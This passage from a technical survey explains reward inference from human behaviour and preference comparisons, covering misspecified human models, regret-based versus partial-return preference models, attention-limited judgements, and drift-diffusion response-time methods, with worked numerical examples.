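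Knowing some of the rewards still helped less than Shah had expected. For example, Algorithm 1 did worse than Algorithm 2 on both overconfident demonstrators. The researchers think this is because most of the demonstrators really were close to optimal, and only Algorithm 2 made use of that fact.

The network was a large source of error. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered rewards that earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 88.5% for Algorithm 2. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but in its full results that figure is for a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and the rewards.) The network performed only ten rounds of value iteration, while opposite corners of the grid are 26 moves apart. Shah told Filan that ten rounds were probably too few for optimal planning. An earlier version had learned so badly that he worked out the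 right weights by hand, found that the network couldn't represent them, and added a layer.

Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this for the six demonstrators without noise. In these grids, the exact planner lost little reward by assuming near-optimal behaviour, although the assumption was wrong for five of the six, and it beat both learning algorithms on every one. With the plain Boltzmann demonstrator, however, it earned only 8.7%, compared with 91.4% for Algorithm 1. An algorithm that assumes nearly perfect choices has to explain random steps by inferring rewards that do not exist.

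Errors about bias lowered the score so little partly because of how the score was calculated. Shah told Filan that it depended mostly on finding the single most valuable cell. Even a biased demonstrator reveals the location of that cell by eventually reaching it, and a policy that goes there and stays earns most of the reward. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm recovered the rest of what the demonstrator wanted.

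### Better predictions from worse rewards

Shah and colleagues also ran Algorithm 2 without its near-optimal starting point, and the average score fell to 2.6%. Shah explained that a random reward function would score about zero in these grids, because the rewards and penalties roughly balance. The score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests the inferred rewards no longer depended on the demonstrator.

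The researchers then moved the walls, kept the rewards where they were, and tested how often each algorithm's planner and rewards together predicted the demonstrator's actions. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator.

| Algorithm | Reward earned | Actions predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 2 without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5% | 63.6% |
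| Algorithm 1 | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that copies an optimal agent | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that copies a Boltzmann agent | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |

For all twelve demonstrators, the version with worthless rewards predicted best and the exact planner predicted worst. Without the near-optimal start, training could turn the planner into anything that reproduced the behaviour, so its predictions could improve without the rewards becoming meaningful. Ordinary training had produced something close to the indifferent planner from the corridor.

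Ties between equally good actions help explain the exact planner's poor predictions. If the best cell is three squares up and three to the right across open floor, moving up and moving right are equally good. The demonstrator's program may always break the tie by picking the first move on its list. A network can learn this pattern, even though the pattern reveals nothing about what the demonstrator wants. An exact planner can't learn it, so whenever the planner picks the other move, that counts as an error on the test.

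The researchers note that ties make high accuracy difficult, but ties probably don't account for the whole gap. Guessing at random among the five actions (four moves and staying put) would be right 20% of the time, and guessing between two tied actions would be right half the time. The planner had nearly perfect rewards, so its accuracy of 25.7% is surprisingly low. Whatever the cause, anyone who had chosen among these algorithms by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with useless rewards.

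### Learning rewards directly from labelled behaviour

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) leaves out the planner. Its training data cover many tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. One network compresses the behaviour into a short code for the task, and a second uses this code to estimate the reward in a given state. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimates and the labels. The demonstrator need not have visited the labelled states, so a designer can choose states where the machine is likely to act later.

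The method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. In simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were. Using neural networks therefore does not necessarily cause the losses seen in the 2019 experiment. The method can also learn from a gesture, which communicates a goal without doing anything to achieve it.

With enough data, the method makes the best estimate that the behaviour permits, but that estimate can still be wrong for everyone. Suppose half the late-starting students in the training data value finishing on time at 10, the other half value it at 0, and both groups behave identically. The estimate with the smallest squared error is 5, which is wrong for every student, and adding more students in the same proportions won't change it.

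The method can be used on real people only if they have the same mixture of wants and flaws as the people in the training data, though nobody has to describe those flaws. Someone must also know the true rewards for the training tasks. In a laboratory game, the instructions can specify them. For the students, someone would first have to find out how much each of them cared about the deadline, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

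### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

Any practical model of how people decide will be somewhat wrong, and checking its predictions may not reveal where. Steinhardt and Evans gave the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if it gets the plan wrong on two days, it scores lower than the model with the wrong reward. The first model's mistake becomes obvious only when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the model predicts that the person will ignore it.

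They expected this problem to get worse as plans get longer, and they doubted that ordinary data would help much. Internet services more often have short records of many people than long records of one person. Even a long record may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam that the reading was for. Errors can also enter before any inference about planning begins. If a pilot instinctively hits back at an attacker and software labels this a deliberate action, the label already rests on a contentious assumption about the pilot's mind.

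Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model guarantees a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a) / M(a)), where the sum runs over the possible actions a.

P(a) is the true probability of action a, and M(a) is its probability under the model. D is zero if the model is exactly right. If a person picks one of two options 90% of the time and the model predicts 80%, D is about 0.04.

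They first show that no such guarantee exists when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observations, they could construct a person who differs from the model by as little as they liked in every state and under every reward function, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The error can be about half the width of the range of rewards under consideration.

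One example from Hong and colleagues amounts to a slider that runs from 0 to 1. Some people want it low and others want it high, and an observer sees one person set it to 1. A model with only Boltzmann noise implies that this person wants it high. Suppose, however, that people who want it low greatly overvalue a tiny range of positions next to 1. If the range is narrow enough, they will hardly ever choose a position inside it, so the model still describes their behaviour almost perfectly. But the model is wrong about the person in the example, who wants the slider low and happened to choose a position in that range. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because people's errors have to coincide exactly with the actions the observer recorded.

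Their second result is a guarantee that applies under two conditions:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · (average D over the states the person visits).

The first condition is that the data would identify the true reward if the model were correct. The second is log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the unknown reward, to bend downwards everywhere by at least c. This means that once a rising reward has started to make an action less likely, a further rise can't make it more likely again. If c is 2 and the average D is 0.04, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.2.

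The second condition can fail even in a tiny environment, although it sounds natural. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. In one 3-by-3 grid, however, moving up from the centre is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Hong and colleagues then tested less contrived errors. In their 8-by-4 gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby cell worth 1 or travel past lava to a goal worth 3, and the algorithm had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the 30% chance of slipping and set off for the goal too readily. Others cared too little about the future and preferred the nearer cell. In both cases, a small error in the model of the person led to a small error in the inferred value.

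They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then tried models of the players ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the algorithm inferred the pad's location.

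These results are encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number. An algorithm that has to infer many rewards at once has more ways to misinterpret a mistake as a preference. The guarantee can also be very loose. For false beliefs about slipping, the limit on D contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 2,500 at the γ of 0.98 used in the gridworlds, so even a small false belief could allow a large error. The guarantee also covers only the distance between the two reward functions, and in some environments a small distance leads to a large loss when a machine acts on the wrong one.

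### Wrong assumptions that do little harm

Some wrong assumptions about how people decide still lead a machine to act correctly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate studied when this happens. According to the summary in *Supervised Reward Inference*, they proved that a wrong model of the person almost always produces a wrong reward function. But the Boltzmann assumption still leads to the optimal policies if there is enough data and the person takes optimal actions more often than other actions.

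Since the Boltzmann formula gives the highest value to the most frequent action, a machine that maximises the inferred rewards will do whatever the person does most often in each state. This works for someone who chooses well six times out of ten, but not for the late-starting student. Even when it works, the sizes of the rewards may be wrong. A machine might correctly learn that the detour around the rug is worth taking but misjudge how much longer the detour could get before the rug became the better choice.

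Shah had moved towards a similar view by the time of his interview with Filan. He said a model of a person mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and that the Boltzmann model does both. He still expected the model to treat systematic mistakes as preferences. He also said he was not at all convinced his own study would matter for aligning advanced AI.

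A wrong value of β is the best understood of these errors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) analyses a setting where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the presence of a rug, and the demonstrator follows a version of the Boltzmann model in which they value randomness as well as reward. As in the simpler Boltzmann model, an algorithm that assumes half the true β will infer every weight to be twice its true value, provided the doubled weights stay within the range the algorithm allows.

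A machine that simply maximised these rewards would lose nothing. In this setting, though, the machine also values some randomness, and the scale of the rewards determines how much it uses. If the weights are too large, it acts less randomly than it should. Villin and colleagues proved that the resulting loss is at most proportional to

(true β / assumed β − 1)².

Reducing the mismatch from 20% to 10% therefore cuts the maximum loss to a quarter. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove this loss. The result also assumes that one β applies to all the data, which isn't true if some people choose more carefully than others.

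Their main experiments show how much an inference can depend on the assumed decision process. The algorithm could choose which of 100 random mazes to show a simulated demonstrator next, and it often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then moved at random, so the algorithm inferred that all the cells within reach were equally good. That inference was correct because the demonstrator followed the assumed formula. A real person in the same maze might wander in search of a way through, and the algorithm would wrongly infer that they were indifferent between the cells.

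### Limits on mistakes instead of a model of them

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids specifying how people decide. It assumes only that several demonstrators share a reward function and that each falls short of the best possible score by at most a stated amount, ε. A reward function is feasible if every demonstrator stays within their limit under it.

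In the grid with the rug, the straight route earns 8 − c and the detour earns 6, where c is the charge for the rug. Suppose Ana takes the detour, Ben walks over the rug, and ε is 1 for both. Ana's choice requires 8 − c to be at most 7, so c is at least 1. Ben's requires 6 to be at most 9 − c, so c is at most 3. Their choices conflict, but together they place c between 1 and 3. If both choices had to be optimal, c could only be 2.

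Adding a demonstrator can narrow the feasible set but never widen it. As in ordinary IRL, the set always includes a useless reward function that gives every action the same reward. The method therefore selects the feasible reward function that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline, such as someone who moves at random.

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that could carry a walker from one cell to another. Each demonstrator knew about only some of the portals. In one test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to 20. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The table shows how far the truly best behaviour falls short of the optimum when scored by the inferred rewards, averaged over 20 random maps. Zero means that the truly best behaviour is optimal under the inferred rewards.

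| What the demonstrators knew | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| A different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| A different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because no demonstrator came close to knowing the whole grid. Maximum-entropy IRL, which is closely related to the Boltzmann model, tends to give high rewards to frequent actions. For any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators didn't know it existed, so adding demonstrators mostly added examples of ignoring it. The feasible-set method could combine what each demonstrator knew.

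Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. Their method learned scores that ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

The method still depends on someone supplying ε. If the limit is too strict, it can exclude the true reward function, and if it is too loose, it excludes very little. When the right value is unknown, one suggestion is to start with a loose limit and tighten it while checking performance.

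The late-starting student shows why this can be difficult. If finishing on time is worth 10 points more to the student than missing the deadline, starting late nine times out of ten loses an average of 9 points. The limit must then be at least 9, which is loose enough to allow a reward function under which the student prefers to miss deadlines. The portal walkers could make up for one another's ignorance because each knew something different. But if every student underestimates the work in the same way, more students won't reveal the mistake.

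## How people judge which of two behaviours is better

A student who always starts papers too late may still recognise good planning in someone else's work. Suppose the student sees records of two weeks, one of rest and one of steady writing, and chooses the better one so that an algorithm can learn from the choice. The student might choose the week of rest because it was more pleasant, or the week of writing because it left the paper nearly finished. Judging the weeks is therefore a decision process of its own, and an algorithm that learns from such judgements needs a model of it.

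### Comparing outcomes or comparing decisions

Researchers usually show people two segments, which are short recordings of behaviour with the same number of moves. Most algorithms assume that people compare partial returns. The partial return G of a segment is the sum of the rewards collected within it. With β set to 1, the standard comparison formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)))).

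Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare the quality of the decisions instead. Their model uses the regret of a segment, which adds up how far each move falls short of the best one:

regret = Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)), where the sum runs over the moves in the segment.

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the most it could expect after taking action a there. The best move in a state has zero regret and every other move has positive regret. If each move has only one possible result, the sum simplifies to

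regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end)).

The probability of preferring A then has the same form as before, with regret(B) − regret(A) in place of G(A) − G(B).

Suppose each move earns a reward of −1 and the goal is six cells away. In one segment the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away from it. Both partial returns are −2, so the partial-return model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred. The best possible total from the starting cell is −6. The first segment ends four cells from the goal, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. The second ends eight cells away, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

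The two models can also rank segments in opposite orders. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape loses points, so the car about to crash has the higher partial return, but the car that escaped has the lower regret. The models also differ on lottery tickets. A winning ticket has a higher partial return than a losing one, but both have the same regret because buying either was the same decision.

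The regret model rests on the stronger assumption that people can recognise good moves when they see them. Knox and colleagues accept that this assumption is less realistic in tasks where the person has little expertise.

### What each kind of answer can identify

Knox and colleagues also compared how much an algorithm could learn from each kind of answer. They proved that an algorithm can identify the best policies from regret-based answers if it has unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments of a given length, and knows how the environment works and which model the person follows. Segments made only of best moves have zero regret, so no other segment is preferred to them more than half the time. The algorithm can therefore identify these segments, which together contain every best move in every state. The proof requires only that people choose the segment with less regret more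 than half the time, and choose each equally often when the regrets are equal.

Partial-return answers don't always determine the best policies, for three reasons:

- **Tasks that can end early.** If the reward for each move changes from −1 to +1, both segments gain the same amount and no answer changes. But an agent that earns 1 per move would avoid the goal forever.
- **Gambles judged without noise.** Suppose a safe option pays 0 and a gamble pays either w or −10, with equal chances. People who never err will rank a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, whether w is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if w is above 10. Noisy answers could reveal w, because their frequencies depend on the sizes of the rewards.
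- **Segments of a single move.** These answers contain no information about how much the person discounts later rewards.

The result for regret takes the person's decision process as given, so it doesn't overturn the argument that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want.

An algorithm can also go wrong by assuming partial return when people answer by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this case. Regret and partial return are both sums over moves, so the algorithm can fit the answers by treating each move's shortfall as a negative reward. In the six-cell example, it would infer a reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away, when the true reward is −1 for every step. An agent using the inferred rewards would still reach the goal. But if the goal moved, the agent would keep heading to the old location,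 because the algorithm has treated steps towards that location as what the person wants.

### Fifty people judge a delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a 10-by-10 gridworld in which a van makes deliveries. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. The researchers recruited participants online, described the points to them as dollars, and had them drive the van before judging. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers excluded people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

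The researchers scored each model by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's answer, so lower scores are better. A coin flip scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model predicted best, but by a small margin, and it left much of what people answered unexplained. This is partly because people could also call two segments equally good, and no model can score better than 0.69 on those answers.

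Pairs with the same difference in partial return give more direct evidence. Among them, people still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more (correlations of at least 0.3), so they must have been considering something besides the rewards within each segment.

Knox and colleagues then used each model to learn a reward function from the answers and calculated the best policy for that function. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model's policies almost always earned more reward.

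The partial-return model did this well only because the researchers collected extra answers to help it. Without them, its policies did worse than driving at random. The extra pairs included segments that ended early, which show whether each move loses or gains points, because the shorter segment contains fewer moves. A practical disadvantage of the regret model is that the algorithm must recompute the best behaviour, at least approximately, each time it revises its estimate of the rewards. This calculation would be much harder for a robot in a house than for the delivery task, which has only six unknown reward values.

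### Training people to answer as the algorithm expects

Instead of fitting the model to people, researchers can try to fit people's answers to the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which they first released in 2025, tested three ways of doing so in the delivery task:

- They displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it.
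- They taught people to calculate one of these quantities and gave them feedback on practice comparisons. In a follow-up, people learned the rule in the delivery task and then judged a spaceship task with different rewards.
- They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", one group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage partial return, and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret.

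The table shows how often people's answers matched what the target model would predict if there were no noise.

| Intervention | Target model | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same task | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same task | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
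| Training, new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Without any intervention, answers matched regret more often than partial return in every experiment, which supports the earlier study. Training people in regret had no effect in the new task, perhaps because the training tired them. They found it harder to stay focused than people trained in partial return did. The question about decision-making had no significant effect either. In another test, where tunnels moved the van to random places, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes significantly shifted answers towards regret instead. The effect of a new wording is therefore hard to predict.

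A closer match with the model didn't guarantee a better reward function. People trained to use partial return in the delivery task followed it fairly well, but the reward functions learned from their answers were poor. Few of the pairs they judged included a segment that ended early. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached the destination early.

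These methods measure a person's preferences rather than create them if the person's reward function stays the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that it does, and that the methods change only how the person turns it into answers. This is convincing for their experiments, because participants had learned what everything was worth and had passed a test on it. But displaying the quantity nearly gives people the answer, and it requires knowing the rewards in advance. The researchers present this method only as a proof of concept.

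Outside the laboratory, nobody teaches people their rewards first, so it is harder to tell whether training has changed what they want or only what they report. Asking people whether they agree with the rule they learned is one useful check. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to judge by regret rated their rule 6.3 on average, and those trained to judge by partial return rated theirs 4.2. Training in regret therefore seems to have helped people apply a standard they already accepted, while training in partial return often led them to give answers they did not fully agree with.

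This evidence is limited because only ten people remained in each group after exclusions. The researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the untrained group and 9 of 19 from the group trained in partial return, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret. The groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

It may be better to treat the two rules as different questions, both worth asking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers to both and labelling each answer with the question it responds to, so that the algorithm can use that information. In the lottery example, partial-return answers show that people would rather win than lose, while regret answers show that they think buying a ticket is a bad idea.

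### What people expect to happen next

The regret model assumes that people know how the environment works and what the best behaviour in it would be. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replaced this assumption with the person's own expectations, which may be wrong. In their model, people compare the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end).

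Here V(end) is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come after the segment ends.

One example is a robot looking for treasure in a grid that some people believe wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right. Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells. The robot starts in cell 2 and the treasure is in cell 7. The treasure is worth 10 points, and the robot loses 1 point for each move. In segment A the robot moves one cell left, and in segment B it moves two cells right.

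| What the person believes | Bootstrapped return of A | Bootstrapped return of B | Preferred segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The row ends at cell 1 | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |
| The row wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A |

Both people want the treasure. If the row doesn't wrap around and someone prefers A, an algorithm that assumes regret has to infer that the left-hand end is rewarding in itself, whereas one that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to a high V for cell 1 without changing the rewards. Similarly, someone judging chess games may favour segments where a player captures the queen, but only because they expect the capture to lead to a win.

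Choices can separate the rewards from V because segments that end in the same state have the same V, so a comparison between them depends only on the rewards collected along the way. Marklund and Van Roy proved a general result by assuming that a reward function can represent the person's preferences between complete futures, and that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The imagined future can be mistaken, but it must follow consistent rules, and the segment's influence on it must eventually fade. They proved that if r and V together reproduce all the person's choices, then r ranks complete futures as the person does.

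The model can also work when some of its assumptions about how people decide are wrong. If people actually compare partial returns, the algorithm can set V to zero and still find suitable rewards. But an algorithm that assumes partial return generally fails when people also count what they expect to come later, because it treats those expectations as rewards. Marklund and Van Roy recovered rewards from simulated people with mistaken beliefs, but this doesn't establish that real people follow the model. Knox and colleagues had tested a related version on their human answers, using the best possible future reward in place of the person's estimate, and it did no better than the regret model.

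What someone expects to happen after a segment also depends on how capable they think the agent is. Suppose one segment leaves a robot at the edge of an icy shortcut and another leaves it on a long, safe road. Two judges may both want the robot to arrive safely, but one may prefer the shortcut because they think the robot is skilful, while the other may prefer the road because they think it is clumsy. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) tested this idea with people and found that their beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs.

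Dandekar's theory bounds the error in the final policy in terms of how far the person's beliefs about the agent are from an ideal set of beliefs. In simulated experiments, it was often better for judges not to assume the agent would behave optimally. This is a problem for the regret model, which scores every move by what an optimal agent could do next. If a robot will slip on ice, its judge needs to take that into account. But if the judge rejects a shortcut across the ice only because the robot is clumsy, the algorithm shouldn't treat this as evidence that the judge dislikes shortcuts, since the robot may improve.

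### Adjusting β when an answer looks biased

Most chatbot training treats a whole answer as one move, so the differences between these models largely disappear. The person judging the answers can still make mistakes. In the Linda problem, people read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

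Horter and colleagues, whose method lowers β for such answers, set it by this formula:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D))).

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the person's choice reflects a bias, θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around that value. D depends on both the question and the person's answer, so someone who correctly chooses "bank teller" still has a high β even though the question can mislead people.

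Suppose three people choose the biased answer and one chooses the sound answer. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, the biased choices have a β of 0.02 if their D is 0.9, and the sound choice has a β of 0.98 if its D is 0.1. The best fit then scores the sound answer about 3.6 higher than the biased one, whereas with β fixed at 1 the biased answer would score higher. In general, the sound answer scores higher if its β multiplied by its number of votes exceeds the same product for the biased answer.

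The experiments followed this pattern. After training on choices in the same three-to-one ratio, models with an adjusted β gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time on a large set of questions, compared with 42.4% for the model before this training and about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed β. When biased choices outnumbered sound ones by five to one, the adjusted method still reached 53.5%.

The improvement depended on whether the second language model could identify the bias. For the 21 types of bias it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the adjusted method beat a fixed β by more than 80 percentage points. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers treated one answer to each question as correct.

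Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model discount people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic. Their defence is that they do this only where long-running psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. This defence works well for the Linda problem, because probability theory determines the right answer. Discounting is harder to justify when someone prefers a reassuring answer to a blunt one, since that preference could be a bias or a reasonable wish.

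### Differences that people don't notice

Judges can also miss an important difference without being biased towards either answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, modelled this using log odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for an answer chosen with probability p:

log odds = η + β·Δ.

Δ is how much better one answer would seem after careful thought. β is how much attention the difference receives, and η is any tendency to choose an answer for other reasons, such as its length or position. The form comes from economic models of rational inattention, in which people limit how carefully they look because attention takes effort.

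If η is zero and one answer is slightly clearer than another (Δ = 0.1, β = 1), people choose the clearer answer 52.5% of the time. They also choose the better answer 52.5% of the time when the other answer is fluent but contains a serious error that few people will notice (Δ = 5, β = 0.02). The standard comparison model treats the two answers as nearly equal in both cases, although overlooking the error could do far more harm than choosing the less clear answer.

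Unequal attention can reverse a ranking even when each individual vote count favours the better answer. In Xing's example, people who thought carefully would value answers A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of scale, the votes are as follows.

| Pair | Difference in value (Δ) | Attention (β) | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
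| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

A beats both B and C. But when people compare every pair equally often, the standard model ranks answers by the sum of their vote shares. A's total is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 and B's is 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28, so the model ranks B first. B gets too much credit because its advantage over C is easy to see, and more votes in the same proportions won't correct this.

No single set of scores can fit these votes exactly. If one could, the log odds of A over C would equal those of A over B plus those of B over C, which is 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but they are only 0.4. Xing looked for similar inconsistencies in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, measured by squared size, didn't fit any set of scores, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008).

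This is a real but small departure from the standard model, and limited attention may not be the cause. The votes come from many people and cover many kinds of question, and combining groups that each have consistent preferences can produce the same pattern. The excess was largest for coding questions, where judging an answer may require more attention, but this is only suggestive evidence for limited attention.

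Low attention also makes votes much less informative. Suppose η is zero, β is known, and two answers differ in value by δ. By Xing's formula, identifying the better answer with an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 3.24 / (β·δ)² votes. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this is 324 votes, and halving the attention raises it to 1,296. Getting people to look more carefully at a few answers can therefore be more useful than collecting many quick votes.

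In practice β is unknown and can't be inferred from the votes alone. For any values an algorithm might assign to the answers, and any amounts of attention, some values of η reproduce the votes exactly. Adjusting β therefore requires other evidence, such as how long the person took to answer.

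## Response times as evidence of how a choice was made

Two readers compare the same pair of chatbot answers, and both choose the first. One decides at once, while the other hesitates for half a minute. The two choices count the same in the usual comparison model, but the first reader probably saw a bigger difference between the answers. Experiments in psychology and economics have often found that people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Recording response times takes no extra effort from the person choosing, and it provides evidence missing from the votes when judges pay unequal attention.

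### From evidence to a choice

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, describes a choice between two options as a build-up of noisy evidence. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, used a simple version of it to train reward models. In this version, a choice happens as follows:

1. The evidence starts at 0, midway between a boundary at +a and another at −a.
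2. It drifts at a rate v, the value of the first option minus the value of the second, so it tends to rise if the first is better.
3. Random noise also pushes it up and down. Without the boundaries, the evidence after time τ would average v·τ, with a variance of τ.
4. The person stops when the evidence reaches a boundary, and chooses the first option at +a or the second at −a.

A person with a higher a waits for more evidence, and so chooses more slowly but more accurately. If the first option is better, the model gives

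P(choose the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) · tanh(av).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. With a = 1 and v = 0.5, the person picks the better option 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units of time on average. Raising v to 2 increases the share of better choices to 98% and cuts the average time to 0.48 units.

The first formula is the usual comparison model with β = 2a, so β now measures how much evidence the person wants before deciding. If we code a choice of the better option as +1 and a choice of the worse one as −1, the mean choice is tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean time cancels the tanh:

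mean choice / mean time = v / a.

In the two examples this gives 0.46 / 0.92 = 0.5 and 0.96 / 0.48 = 2, which are the original values of v.

Response times can therefore distinguish between two people whose choices alone look the same. Someone with a = 1 and v = 2 and someone with a = 2 and v = 1 both pick the better option 98% of the time. But the second person, who cares half as much and is twice as cautious, takes four times as long to decide.

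Response times leave some ambiguity, because a person's choices and times would stay the same if their values, boundaries and noise all doubled. Researchers usually fix the noise at 1, so comparing the strength of two people's preferences assumes that their evidence is equally noisy.

### Where times add the most

The table uses Sawarni and colleagues' formulas for large samples, with a = 1. The last two columns show how many times one pair must be compared to estimate v with a standard error of 0.2.

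| Difference in value (v) | Chooses the better option | Mean time | Comparisons needed, choices only | Comparisons needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 32 | 27 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 354 | 52 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | about 18,600 | 100 |

Response times help most when choices are nearly unanimous. Twenty choices would probably all favour the better option whether v is 2 or 4, but the mean time at 4 is about half the mean time at 2. Choices are more informative when the options are nearly tied. As v rises from 0 to 0.5, the share choosing the better option rises from 50% to 73%, while the mean time falls only from 1 to 0.92. For reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, the researchers proved that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The error grows much more slowly when response times are used as well.

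A dataset for training a reward model usually contains each pair only once, so an algorithm can't average the times for each pair. It has to predict a mean time t from the features of the pair. It can then estimate the difference in reward, r, by minimising (y − r·t)², where y is +1 or −1, so that r·t matches the choices. With this method, an error in t directly causes an error in r. If the true difference, v, is 2 and t is 10% too low, the estimate is 2.22.

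Sawarni and colleagues instead minimise

(y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²,

where T is the recorded time and r₀ is a rough first estimate of v, which can come from choices alone. The extra term corrects for the gap between recorded and predicted times. If t and r₀ are both 10% too low, the new estimate is 2.02. Each error matters only when multiplied by another error, so the method can tolerate a mediocre prediction of the times.

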